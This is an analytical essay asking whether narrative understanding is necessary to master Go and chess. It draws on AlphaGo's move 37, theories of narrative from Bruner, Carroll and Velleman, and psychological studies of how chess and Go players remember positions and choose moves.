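# Is narrative understanding needed to master games? What self-taught Go and chess programs show

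## The claim that Go is played through stories

Go and chess are two-player board games in which both sides see the whole position and chance plays no part. For centuries people have learned them from teachers and books, through named shapes, proverbs, plans and commented games in which every move serves a player's purpose. In 2016 a computer program beat one of the world's best Go players, and by 2018 its successors had surpassed every human at Go and chess after training only against themselves. This raises the question of whether mastering such a game, meaning playing at least as well as the best humans, requires narrative understanding. A narrative connects events in time through the purposes of agents, so that later events make sense in light of earlier ones. Narrative understanding is the ability to grasp a game as a narrative and to use that narrative to choose or judge moves.

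### The game and its vocabulary

Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones never move once placed. The object is to surround a larger area of the board than the opponent does, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017). The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties, and connected stones of one colour share theirs. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with one eye can still be captured, because the opponent can fill all the liberties outside it and then play into the eye. A group with two eyes is safe, because a stone played into either eye would have no liberties and the group would still have the other eye. A player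 may not recapture immediately if doing so would recreate the previous position. When both players pass, they count their territory, which is the empty points their living stones enclose, plus either stones on the board or prisoners, depending on the rule set.

Players have worked out everything else from these rules and named much of it. The ladder is among the first things a beginner learns. Suppose a white stone has one liberty left. White extends it and now has two, Black takes one away, and White must extend again. The chase runs diagonally across the board, one forced move at a time, until it reaches the edge and Black captures the whole chain. If another white stone already stands in the path, the chain connects to it and escapes, and Black is left with a long staircase of weak stones. A single stone in one corner can therefore decide a fight in the opposite one. Playing out a ladder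 that does not work, called a broken ladder, is normally a beginner's mistake, but according to the games magazine Kill Screen, the Korean player Lee Sedol did it to his own advantage in a professional game in 2003.

Joseki are standard corner sequences that professionals regard as fair to both sides. Proverbs offer rougher advice, and one warns people who don't know ladders not to play Go. Players also describe shapes as "light" or "heavy" and talk of *aji*, the latent possibilities in a position. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* observed that such concepts are much harder to turn into an algorithm than the rules are.

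### Networks, self-play and search

A computer that could follow every line of play to its end would need none of this vocabulary, but Go is too large for that. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts a game at about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each. This gives a tree of 250 to the power of 150, or roughly 10 to the power of 360, positions, compared with an estimated 10 to the power of 80 atoms in the observable universe.

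AlphaGo, the program that played in 2016, got around the obstacle by combining learned judgement with limited calculation. The judgement came from neural networks, which are mathematical functions containing a great many adjustable numbers. A network takes a board position as input, transforms it through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs an answer. In training, an algorithm compares the answer with the desired one and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After millions of examples, the network gives useful answers even for positions it wasn't trained on. AlphaGo needed two kinds of answer: a policy, which is a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is an estimate of who will win.

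The examples can come from human games or from self-play, in which a program learns only from games against versions of itself. The program becomes more likely to repeat the winner's moves and less likely to repeat the loser's.

Tree search does the calculating. From the current position, the program tries a move, then a reply, then a reply to that, and after some depth it uses the value network to assess the position it has reached. It repeats this many times, spending most of its effort on moves that have turned out well so far and some on moves it has barely looked at. The policy keeps the tree narrow by letting the search neglect most of the 250 choices, and the value estimate keeps it shallow by letting the search stop before the end of the game.

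### Move 37

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, built AlphaGo. In October 2015 the program beat Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, by five games to nil. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, studied those games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo by five games to nil or, at worst, four to one. He played it in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and lost by four games to one. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes how each game went.

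The move people still discuss is move 37 of game two, played on 10 March. AlphaGo, as Black, placed a stone diagonally against a lone white stone on the right side of the board, from the direction of the centre. This is called a shoulder hit, and it is meant to press the enemy stone towards the edge. Players normally made it on the fourth line, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which according to the teaching of the time gave White too much territory along the side in return for an uncertain gain in the centre.

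Michael Redmond, who was commentating in English and holds the highest professional rank (9 dan), called it "a very surprising move" and added, "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move." His colleague thought it was a mistake. In the forum thread *What was so great about Move 37*, one viewer later recalled that Redmond placed the stone on his display board, then moved it because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee left the room. Dean says Lee thought for more than 12 minutes, while journalists at the time reported nearly 15. AlphaGo won, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt ahead.

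Fan Hui was also in the building. He had spent the five months since his own defeat playing against the program and advising its makers. "It's not a human move," he told Cade Metz for a Wired report that cur.at reproduces. At first Fan thought the move odd. It seemed unconnected to anything before it, and it left a group of black stones in the lower half of the board without support. After about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the 18 black stones already in place, and from then on he kept calling it beautiful.

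In those ten seconds, Fan went from seeing an isolated event to seeing one that made sense in light of earlier ones, which is close to the definition of narrative given above. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, did something similar on the day of the game. At move 13 AlphaGo had neglected an extension at the bottom that professionals always make first. At move 15 it had played a peep, a threat to cut through the opponent's stones, far earlier than is customary. Kierulf connected these unconventional choices with move 29 and then with move 37, which made "the whole thing work" and left Black with ten points of territory in the area. This is a plot, in which an early risk brings a later reward. But Kierulf and Fan supplied the story after the move had been played, and their success is no evidence that anything like it went on inside the program.

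Move 37 is also famous because AlphaGo put the probability that a human would play it at one in ten thousand. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, found the figure when he went back to the control room after the game and looked up the program's calculations, as he explained in a second Wired article, which a blog reposted as *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). The figure came from a policy network trained only to predict human moves. In the design that Silver (2016) had published in *Nature* that January, the network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and for each one the algorithm raised the probability of the move that the human player had chosen. The figure therefore estimates how often strong human players would choose that point. It does not measure the quality of the move, though retellings often treat it as a measure of genius or as the odds against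 the move's being good.

The estimate is still very low. With 36 stones played, about 325 points were empty, so someone choosing among them at random would have picked this move about thirty times as often as the network predicted a strong human would. The players in its training data avoided moves of this kind rather than merely overlooking them. AlphaGo played the move because its search examined it despite the low probability, and the positions that followed looked promising.

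Google reported after the match that Lee's move 78 in game four, which led to his only win, had the same one-in-ten-thousand probability. A human found that move during play, so the figure cannot mark a border between human and machine play. Move 37 is also not unusual for later programs. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) presents an analysis by KataGo, a strong open-source program, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. In the forum thread, a commenter who identifies himself as KataGo's main developer reports that a recent network gives the move a probability of about 25 per cent before any search. He adds that the assessment of the game hardly changes across move 37 and the two or three moves after it, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both sides had other options about as good. By his account, move 37 was a sound move that human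 habit had ruled out, and it did not decide the game.

### Two essays and four premises

Within days of the game, people were drawing conclusions about the human mind. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky suggested on Twitter that AlphaGo's advantage was being able to learn from a billion games, while a human's was being able to learn from three. He thought people can "construct narratives that create predictions". Mike Loukides discussed this idea in an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly after game four. He described himself as a poor Go player and offered a reflection rather than a study. On 14 March, Kill Screen published a similar essay with more about the culture of Go, including bamboo joints, ladders and the legendary matches that players still retell. Together, the two essays amount to an argument with four premises.

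1. Human play is narrative. A player asks what she is trying to do and what her opponent is trying to do: reduce the territory in the upper left, say, or strengthen a position elsewhere. Loukides thought that fairly inexperienced players can watch such stories unfold, and that it takes far more experience to answer them and impose one's own. On his view Go is harder than chess because more stories fit on the larger board at once, and each has to be weighed against the rest.

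2. Narrative lets people learn from few games. Loukides suggested that it may be what allows people to learn Go in a few thousand games instead of millions. He cited a proverb that the way to learn is to lose your first 1,000 games, which a modern version cuts to 50.

3. Narrative also traps them. A player who is following a story may go on pursuing a goal after it has stopped being the biggest thing on the board, or may see what she wants to see and miss an unorthodox chance.

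4. AlphaGo has no narratives, "only data, only patterns". Kill Screen likewise wrote of artificial intelligence that "doesn't need metaphors and stories" to simplify its data, and of a program free of a thousand years of books and mentorship.

Kill Screen's statement that AlphaGo "learned by playing against itself" is wrong for the 2016 program, which studied thousands of expert human games before it began self-play, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* confirms. This error weakens the fourth premise as it stood in 2016. If the first premise is true, the people whose games supplied those 30 million positions were following stories when they chose their moves, and the network learned to predict those moves. The data then contained the results of the stories, though not the stories themselves. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, is a cleaner case because it started from the rules with no human games.

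Some of the premises could be true and others false. Three are about people. Only the fourth, which is about a machine, bears directly on whether mastery needs narrative. If AlphaGo had no narratives and still beat Lee Sedol, then narrative was not necessary, whatever it does for human players. The argument therefore depends on what "narratives" means. Loukides's own examples, such as reducing the territory in the upper left, are goals, and a program might pursue a goal through a long sequence of moves without having anything that deserves to be called a story. He also had a stricter sense in mind, since he granted that software can turn a log of events into a story but reserved for humans the capacity "to feel the force behind the story". A program could lack narrative in one of these senses and have it in another.

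Each of the four premises can be tested. Researchers can record what players say and remember while they play, which would provide evidence on the first. Testing the second requires comparing learners who have the usual concepts with learners who have been deprived of them. Counting games is not enough, because a human beginner already knows about chasing and surrounding before she places a stone. If the third is true, experts should miss good moves that conflict with a familiar plan, and should play differently once a machine has shown them the alternative. Testing the fourth requires training a program without human games and then examining what its network has come to represent.

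## What narrative understanding is, and what "necessary" can mean

Loukides used "narrative" loosely. Psychologists and philosophers have defined it more strictly, though they disagree about what turns a series of events into a narrative. Any program that looks ahead has narratives if the definition is loose enough, but only something with feelings could understand a narrative under the strictest definition.

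### Intention, cause and feeling

In *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds*, the psychologist Jerome Bruner (1986) held that people think in two ways, neither reducible to the other. In the paradigmatic mode, a person sorts things into categories, connects them by logic and looks for testable general causes. In the narrative mode, a person thinks about human or human-like intentions and what becomes of them at a particular time and place. A good argument persuades people that it is true, while a good story persuades them that it is lifelike.

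Some theorists think every story has the same structure, in which a breach upsets a settled situation, a crisis follows, and a redress ends it. Bruner found the case for this inconclusive and settled for a looser condition, that "narrative deals with the vicissitudes of intention", meaning that somebody wants something and runs into trouble. He also thought a story must build two landscapes at once. The landscape of action contains agents, goals, situations and instruments. The landscape of consciousness contains what the agents know, think and feel, or fail to. If Oedipus shares Jocasta's bed after learning that she is his mother, rather than before, only the landscape of consciousness changes.

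Go and chess have a full landscape of action but an unusual landscape of consciousness, because both players see the whole board and can differ only in what they have noticed and what they believe about each other. Against best play, whether a move wins depends on the position and a few facts about the past, such as whether a chess king has already moved, but not on what anyone meant by the earlier moves. The best move is therefore the same whether the position arose from a brilliant plan or a string of blunders. However, a player who cannot calculate everything may find that move faster by remembering what each stone was for.

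The philosopher Noël Carroll emphasized causes. In *On the Narrative Connection* (Carroll, 2010), an essay already in print by 2001, he wanted to define the link between events that makes an account of them narrative, rather than whole novels or histories, which also contain description and argument. Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, quotes his distinctions. Annals put events in order of time, and a chronicle does the same for events that concern one subject. In a narrative, the earlier event must also help to cause the later one, in the sense that the later one would not have happened without it in the circumstances. For example, Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, and many centuries later Copernicus proposed it again. The later proposal makes the earlier one significant in retrospect, but if Aristarchus did not influence Copernicus, Carroll considered the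 connection a coincidence rather than a narrative.

In these terms, a bare game record is a chronicle. With causal links added (Black took away a liberty, so White extended), it meets Carroll's standard even if it doesn't mention either player's goals. So Carroll's condition by itself admits accounts that Bruner's would exclude, including a computer's printout of its main line.

Velleman denied that causation makes the difference at all. He took an example from Aristotle, in which a man murders Mitys and a statue of Mitys later falls on the murderer and kills him. This is a good story even if the statue fell by accident. It has an emotional cadence that the pair of astronomers lacks, because the audience feels indignation and then feels it satisfied. On Velleman's account, feelings give a story its beginning and end because they start and finish, whereas causes and effects run on for ever.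 The audience comes away knowing how it feels about the events, which is different from knowing how they came about. Velleman warned that people regularly mistake the first kind of knowledge for the second, and he thought lawyers who argue by telling stories benefit from the mistake.

That warning is useful for games even if you reject the definition. The story of move 37, with its early risk and late reward, turns puzzlement into admiration, and would do so just as well if the program's calculations had never connected the stones in question. The definition is less useful here, because making an audience's feelings part of what a narrative is would settle the question about machines before anyone had examined one. An account that connects moves through the players' purposes combines Bruner's condition with Carroll's, and leaves open whether the person or program following it feels anything.

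### Concepts, plans and hindsight

In Go, a player who sees that a group has two eyes knows that it is safe, and doesn't need to know who attacked it or why. The concept of an eye is reusable knowledge about positions, and it doesn't involve a sequence of events.

Plans have an order, which makes them easier to confuse with stories. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) defines a plan as an intended sequence of actions to achieve a specified goal. Because an opponent interferes, a plan in a game has to branch like a tree, with a continuation for each reply the opponent might make. The paper counts memorised openings and endgames as plans, and reports that a chess grandmaster keeps about a dozen well-practised openings, a few of which change every year. Such a tree has a goal and a sequence, but it need not include any trouble or anything that a player believes.

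Loukides's examples in the O'Reilly essay, such as reducing the upper left, are plans that a player makes and also attributes to her opponent. This notion of narrative is thinner than Bruner's, because "She wants the upper left" leaves out what the opponent knows or fears, and nothing has yet affected her intention. Loukides gets closer to Bruner when he considers an opponent's move that doesn't fit the story the player has been following. The player may have misread the earlier moves, or the opponent may have given up defending an area she cannot hold, spotted something bigger, or wanted to unsettle the player. In these cases intentions change and beliefs turn out to be false, as they do in novels.

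The essay therefore contains two notions of narrative: a thin one, in which a plan is attributed to a player, and a full one, in which intentions meet obstacles and it matters who knows what. Evidence for the thin notion is not evidence for the full one. Even ordinary tree search involves a minimal attribution, because its programmers built in the assumption that every opponent will choose replies that are good for that opponent. Evidence that a network predicts a particular opponent's plan would be more interesting, but it would still show narrative only in the thin sense.

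A causal explanation need not mention a purpose. "The white stone came off the board because Black filled its last liberty" completely explains the capture. A purpose can also be real without explaining the result. For example, Black may have played a move to frighten White but won for some other reason.

Commentary after the game is harder to separate from narrative understanding, since it usually is a narrative. But only understanding that a player has before the result can guide a move. Velleman discusses two philosophers of history who considered how people understand a story at different points in time. W. B. Gallie compared following a story to watching a cricket match, in which the spectator knows there will be a result but not what it will be. Louis Mink was interested in readers who already know the ending and can take in the whole at once, as a reader who has finished *Treasure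 Island* can see each episode as helping or hindering the recovery of the treasure. A player at the board is in the position of Gallie's spectator, while a commentator the next day is in the position of Mink's reader.

Hindsight also makes events look like a plot. *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) describes a plot logic in which events must feel surprising when they happen and inevitable afterwards. Commentators often describe famous moves this way, and the moves seem inevitable largely because we know who won. People also see purpose easily. Bruner cites the psychologist Michotte's films, in which viewers watch one moving object touch another and cannot help seeing the first launch the second. Bruner thought people recognise intention just as immediately. If so, spectators would see purpose in a strong program's moves more or less automatically, and this would tell us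 little about the program.

### The claim that people think in stories

Some researchers have made narrative the basis of human thought in general. Patrick Winston, who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, stated this view most directly. *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis* (2011) proposed that the mechanisms for telling, understanding and recombining stories separate human intelligence from that of other primates. Winston also called story understanding the foundation of all human thinking. In *The Right Way* (2012), he added that story understanding requires an inner language.

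In his best example, a friend told him never to wear gloves while using a table saw. He was puzzled for a moment, then pictured a glove catching in the blade, and he needed no further lesson. He had learned from an event he had never seen or heard described. If narrative lets people learn from very few games, it might work the same way, by letting players imagine what would follow from a mistake without having to make it.

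Winston's group also built a program, Genesis, to show what story understanding could consist of. It took plot summaries in simple English and a small set of rules, such as "If X kills Y, then Y becomes dead", and drew a graph of which events led to which. It then searched the graph for larger patterns such as revenge, defined as a chain in which X harming Y leads to Y harming X. Genesis found revenge in *Macbeth* and in a summary of the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia, though neither text contained the word. When it had no other explanation for an event, it could insert a plausible one that might be false. For example, it gave Macduff's anger at Macbeth as the reason he killed him.

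Chess programs are not evidence against Winston's hypothesis, because he was explaining human intelligence and a machine may find the same moves in a different way. Winston himself observed that engineers could build a system to defeat skilled adults at chess, while nobody could build one with a child's common sense. The hypothesis is weaker in how broadly it uses the word "story". Winston counted following a recipe as a special case of story understanding. If a recipe qualifies, so does any ordered procedure with a goal, and every plan in Go is then a story by definition. If "story" has the narrower meaning that Genesis used for revenge, with agents who want things and harm each other, the claim has real content and could be wrong.

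Roger Schank, another AI researcher and a collaborator of Robert Abelson, took a similar view of knowledge. As Velleman reconstructs it, people store their most memorable experiences as stories they have told themselves, and they understand something new by assimilating it to one of these stories. A Go player would then understand an unfamiliar position by being reminded of an earlier game. Velleman objects that Schank never says which descriptions count as stories. Remembering that a duke died and then a duchess died doesn't make it clearer why a king died and then a queen. In Go, too, a resemblance between two positions might help a player who has no story about either.

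Angus Fletcher, a literary scholar, drew the conclusion about machines that Winston had avoided. In *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels* (Nautilus, 2021), he argues that a computer's calculating circuit can only combine the operations AND, OR and NOT. He treats these operations as equations, which read the same in both directions, since if A equals Z then Z equals A. He adds that causation runs only one way and that neurons also fire only one way, so a connection from neuron A to neuron Z can embody the thought that A causes Z. Because narrative consists of chains of causes and effects, he concludes that brains can run it and computers never will, although he allows that a future machine built on a different technology might. To the objection that a computer is itself a physical thing in which causes have effects, he replies that it exists in time but can process only timeless logic.

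The step about equations fails even for a single circuit. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible input pairs, so nobody can run it backwards from the output to the inputs. More importantly, what a program represents need not resemble its smallest parts. A chess program can store the fact that a pawn moves forward and never back, even though the hardware it runs on has no built-in distinction between forward and back. The claim about neurons has the same fault. It also confuses order with cause, because a signal that passes from A to Z establishes only an order, just as night follows day without day causing it.

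Later evidence also counts against Fletcher's claim that computers could not produce even the clumsiest fairy tale. Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins replied to him in the journal *Narrative* in January 2022, arguing that literary ability in machines was not far off. *Can computers do narrative?* (2022), a blog post, lists the exchange. Elkins now says that AI's development has largely confirmed their reply. She cites a 2025 study of 11,800 stories by language models, which overwhelmingly shared one plot, in which somebody lives in or returns to a small town and resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. The stories are dull, but their characters want something and meet an obstacle.

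Elkins agrees that long fiction remains hard for these systems. She attributes this partly to training that makes them avoid conflict, and partly to the way they write one word after another, with no mechanism for keeping several plots open and working back from the desired ending. Game programs have long had something like that mechanism in tree search. Such a search could produce a surprising move that later looks inevitable, even if no one intended a plot.

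Fletcher's argument counts against the need for narrative in mastering games, whether or not the argument is sound. He grants that computers "dominate strategy games", so if he is right that they cannot think in narrative, dominating a strategy game does not require it. If he is wrong about that, he has given no reason to think that narrative limits what machines can do.

In *Against Narrativity*, the philosopher Galen Strawson (2004) rejected both the psychological claim that people experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they ought to. Some people, whom he calls Diachronic, feel that the self they are now existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. Episodic people know the facts of their past but have little or no such feeling. Strawson describes himself as Episodic and reports no sense of his life as a narrative. His psychological evidence is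 slight, consisting of his own case and his reading of writers such as Montaigne and Virginia Woolf. Lukić (2024) replied that Strawson had at most found a very small number of exceptions, and that these do not amount to an alternative to the narrative view of identity.

A few exceptions would still defeat a claim about everyone. They would not settle much about Go, however, because a person with no story of her life might still follow a game as a story. Strawson's remark about musicians is more relevant. Their past practice shapes how they play without their explicitly remembering it. A Go player's first thousand defeats might likewise improve her play even if she could tell hardly any stories about them.

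### Three cases

Narrative understanding has to make a difference to a player's choices or judgements, so a rough test for it is to remove the purposes and beliefs from an account of the moves and see whether anyone would then choose or judge differently.

When a Go player reads a ladder out to the edge of the board, people call it a chase, which casts one side as the hunter and the other as the quarry. The result doesn't depend on those roles, only on what stands in the ladder's path. The ladder is a concept, reading it out yields a plan, and the count of liberties explains the capture. Deciding whether to start a ladder is less mechanical. The broken ladder that Lee Sedol played in 2003 looks like a mistake until one knows what he wanted elsewhere on the board, but a larger plan is enough to make sense of it, without a story.

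In the O'Reilly essay, Loukides tells a version of the "ear-reddening" game of 1846 in which a young player beat the greatest player of his day with a move that mystified the onlookers. One of them, a doctor who was no expert, noticed that the master's ears had gone red and took it as a sign that he was upset. In a list of the game's moves, the famous move is a coordinate like any other. The story adds the landscape of consciousness, in which the young player has seen something, the master has just realised it, and the doctor can tell from the master's face. It also has Velleman's cadence. But a good player can judge the strength of the move from the list alone. The red ears did help the doctor, who couldn't evaluate the position himself but learned something about it from the reaction of a man who could.

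For the third case, suppose a computer has found a forced mate in chess, a sequence that ends with the king attacked and unable to escape whatever the defender does, but the sequence is so long and shapeless that no grandmaster can say what most of the moves are for. Tablebases, the computed tables of small endgames, contain wins like this. Such a win is a plan in Epstein's sense, with an answer to every reply, and anyone patient enough can check that it works. The only story available is "White wanted to mate", which fits every move equally well. Epstein gives a real counterpart from checkers. Jonathan Schaeffer's team used the program Chinook and a database of 39 trillion positions to prove that the game is a draw with perfect play. When a move was wrong, the only explanation Chinook could give was "there's a better move".

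So play can be perfect even when nobody can give a narrative for it, at least where calculation can reach the end of the game. Through most of a game of Go or chess, no human or machine can calculate every line to its end, so a player needs another way to choose moves. If narrative is necessary at all, it is for choosing moves in those positions.

### Five senses of "necessary"

People who argue about whether mastery needs narrative often have different claims in mind. A program that mastered a game without any narrative would refute only the first of the five claims below.

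1. Narrative understanding may be necessary for any system to reach top strength. This is a universal claim, and one counterexample is enough to sink it. A program trained only by self-play is the obvious candidate, but it may have formed something like narrative on its own, in the thin sense or the full one.

2. It may be necessary for human learners. People calculate slowly and forget a great deal, so they might need stories where a machine does not. A master who learned and plays without them would be a counterexample. Evidence that most masters tell stories would show only that stories are common, or at best that they help.

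3. It may be necessary for learning from little experience. This was Kaminsky's suggestion, and Winston's table saw lends it some support. It applies to machines as well as people. The main rival explanation is the prior knowledge that human beginners bring to the board.

4. It may be necessary for playing with people. Against an opponent who never errs, her beliefs are irrelevant to which move is best. They matter to a player who hopes to provoke a mistake or wants to give a pupil a useful game, and they matter far more in games where partners must cooperate or information is hidden.

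5. It may be necessary for explaining play to people. The need would then lie with the audience, and an explainer might have to supply a story for a move that came about without one. Listeners could find the story satisfying, for the reasons Velleman gives, when it had nothing to do with why the program chose the move.

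## What stories and concepts do for human players

Kaminsky and Loukides assumed that people play Go by following stories. Three hypotheses would fit that impression. Stories may make players stronger by helping them follow both sides' purposes and so find better moves. They may help people learn the game, remember games and pass on what they know, but contribute little to the choice of a move. Or they may merely accompany skill in recognising patterns and calculating. More than one of these could be true, and their relative importance could differ between beginners and masters. Psychologists have collected relevant evidence since the 1940s, mostly from chess and seldom to study the role of stories.

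### What chess masters see

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), he found that masters were very good at picking out the right moves to consider, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and didn't look noticeably further ahead.

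De Groot did find a large difference in memory. After looking at an unfamiliar position for five seconds, his masters and grandmasters could put back 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated this test with one master, one good amateur and one beginner. For middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on his first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's better memory was therefore specific to the kinds of positions that arise in games.

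Chase and Simon explained this with chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player takes in as a unit. A person can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but if each item is a label for a group of four or five pieces, five items cover more than 20 pieces. They filmed the players rebuilding positions and timed the pauses between placements to find where one chunk ended and the next began. They assumed that pieces placed within two seconds of each other belonged to one chunk, and that a longer pause meant the player was recalling another. Simon later estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. On this theory, a player who recognizes a chunk also recalls the moves that usually go with it, which would explain why a master thinks of good moves without searching more than other players.

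A chunk is a concept, not a story, and usually has no name. In a second set of nine positions, the master recognised four within a second because he knew the games they came from. He placed 83 per cent of the pieces correctly in those four and 79 per cent in the other five, so knowing the story behind a position hardly helped him, though one player and nine positions are only weak evidence. He also complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Chase and Simon's explanation was that such positions contain fewer of the groups a master is used to seeing, which is simpler than supposing that he missed the beginning of the story.

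Later work has modified the theory. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, experts keep a small advantage even on random boards. Reingold and Sheridan point out that familiar groups occasionally turn up there by chance. Simon also helped to develop template theory, in which chunks grow into larger structures when a player meets them often. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawns and king position typical of one opening, and slots for the pieces whose squares vary. Because the player only has to fill the slots, she can take in nearly a whole board in a few seconds. The template can also remind her of plans that suit that type of position, so she may know what to do without working out how the position arose or what her opponent was thinking.

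The same kind of memory is linked to skill among people who have only recently learned chess. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports a Mexican experiment with 51 university students who had six months to two years of basic training. They saw 20 positions from strong players' games and 20 random ones, each for five seconds. How well students rebuilt the real positions explained 35 per cent of the differences in their playing strength, while tests of planning and mental flexibility did not predict it. The researchers estimated strength from ten chess puzzles rather than tournament results, and the puzzles may favour people who spot patterns quickly. They did not measure storytelling, so they could not have detected any contribution from it.

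A more direct test is to interfere with one kind of thinking and see whether play suffers. Experimenters have asked chess players to remember positions and solve tactical problems while doing a second task. A task that stopped them from talking silently to themselves had no effect on their performance, but one that occupied their visual and spatial memory made both strong and weak players worse at remembering positions and solving problems. This counts against the idea that players find moves by telling themselves a story in words. However, tactical problems are the ones that calculation can settle, and a player might follow her opponent's purposes without putting them into words.

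### What Go players say while they play

Go has more positions that calculation cannot settle, and its players say a lot about them. For *A Protocol Study of Problem Solving in the Game of Go*, Saito and Yoshikawa (1996) recorded 12 matches at the Japanese telephone company NTT. Opponents played over a computer network from separate rooms and talked freely without hearing each other.

On average, a player considered only 1.5 candidate moves per turn, and these came to mind very quickly. On 80 per cent of turns, she judged the move without looking ahead. On the rest, she looked ahead about four moves on average and 11 at most, almost always along a single line, whereas a program's search branches at every step. She then judged the position at the end of that line, sometimes by its appearance, noting that her stones had good shape, and sometimes by reasoning in words about her own purpose,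 her opponent's, and how several purposes affected one another.

This reasoning about purposes is narrative in the thin sense, and players do it while the game is still undecided. Saito and Yoshikawa thought language mainly served to reduce the number of moves a player has to search. If so, stories contribute to playing strength. But Saito and Yoshikawa inferred this from transcripts and did not compare these players with others who had to play without language. Their figures also limit how much stories can contribute, because players did not look ahead on most turns, and when they did, they often judged the resulting position by its shape.

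People may also talk more when they know they are being recorded. *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, by Burmeister, Saito and colleagues, reports a separate analysis in which Saito and Yoshikawa found that speaking slowed the players down but did not make them play worse. That makes the transcripts more credible as records of normal thinking, though it doesn't show that the spoken reasons caused the moves.

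Yoshikawa, Kojima and Saito (1999), in *Relations between skill and the use of terms*, found that whether players use Go terms during play depends on their skill, not only on how many terms they know. They also recorded games between teams of two, whose members could talk to each other. Intermediate players often discussed their own plan and the opponents' plan at length. Experts used Go terms often but understood a partner's intentions without a full explanation.

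Intermediate players told the most explicit stories. One explanation is that stories help people while they are improving, and practice later turns the reasoning into perception. Chase and Simon proposed something similar for chess, with fast recognition replacing slow, conscious reasoning. Another explanation is that experts still follow the purposes on both sides but can sum them up in a word or two. The three researchers leaned towards the second explanation. They called their hypothesis the iceberg model because it concerns what a term stands for in a player's mind beyond the word itself, and presented it as a guide for further work rather than a result.

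*Various Aspects of Verbal Protocol of Game of Go* (2000), a later NTT paper that draws on many such recordings, hypothesizes that a player first forms a large plan and then looks ahead to check whether she can carry it out. If that is right, she uses the plan to choose which lines to calculate, whether or not she has a story about the opponent.

In *Skilled perception in Go*, Reitman (1976) used the method of timing pauses with one Go master and one beginner, and no single pause length divided the stones into consistent chunks for either player. According to Burmeister and colleagues, she concluded that the groups overlap. This makes sense in Go, because one stone can both strengthen a corner and threaten to cut off a neighbouring group. Reitman's result weakens a simple version of chunking, but it doesn't support the idea that players rely on stories, because the overlapping groups are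 still patterns.

Brain imaging has added little evidence so far. Numenware's *The game of go and the brain*, a blog post, describes a Chinese study in which people playing Go showed activity in a region on the left side of the brain that is usually involved in language. The researchers suggested that the players might have been silently naming Go terms. Even if they were, naming a shape is different from telling a story about it, and activity in that region during play doesn't show that play depends on it.

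### Remembering a game as a story

Stories are more useful for remembering a whole game in order than for remembering a position. Burmeister and colleagues tested memory for the order of moves with three very strong Japanese student amateurs, one ranked 8 dan and two 6 dan. A computer showed the opening moves of a professional game one stone at a time, then cleared the board, and the student had to put the stones back in the order of play. All three came close to perfect scores even when the stones appeared half a second apart.

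The 8-dan player said he made up a "story" as the stones appeared. Moves that fitted it were easy to remember because they made sense. A few that didn't fit stood out, and he remembered those too. Once, a move surprised him, and he later misplaced the move before it but got the following ones right, as if revising the story had kept him from storing the previous stone. One of the 6-dan players said he remembered what the players had been thinking. The other instead said she looked at the whole board between moves and found joseki patterns easy to remember.

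These are the clearest reports of narrative from any of the experiments, but they concern memory rather than choosing moves. They are also self-reports, and not all three players who took part described a story. In a second task, the computer showed only the first stone, and the players had to work out where each later stone had gone. The 8-dan player sometimes entered several moves in a row without waiting for the computer's response and got almost all of them right. The experimenters had not shown him this game, so he must have relied on his knowledge of how openings usually go or have seen the game elsewhere.

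Strong players report that after games against very weak opponents, some of the moves are hard to replay because they "have no meaning". Burmeister and colleagues compare this with random chess positions, where a master's knowledge is also of little help. But a move might seem meaningless because it serves no purpose or because it fits no familiar pattern, and both are true of most bad moves. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need some sequences in which unfamiliar moves served a clear purpose and others in which familiar moves served none.

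### When the story is wrong

In *Chess for Zebras* (2005), the Scottish grandmaster Jonathan Rowson argues that chess players tell themselves stories about a game while they are playing it, and make mistakes as a result. Imagine a player who has spent 20 moves attacking the enemy king. Her opponent offers to exchange queens, which would leave her with a winning endgame. She refuses because an attack is not supposed to end that way, and the attack then fails. Even if she calculated each line correctly, she judged the results by whether they continued her story.

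Rowson's account is the testimony of a strong player, not an experiment. If he is right that stories can lead players to make bad moves, then stories influence how people play. But this does not show that stories make players stronger. The same story might save a player time in nine positions and mislead her in the tenth, and we would have to compare all ten to know whether it helped her overall.

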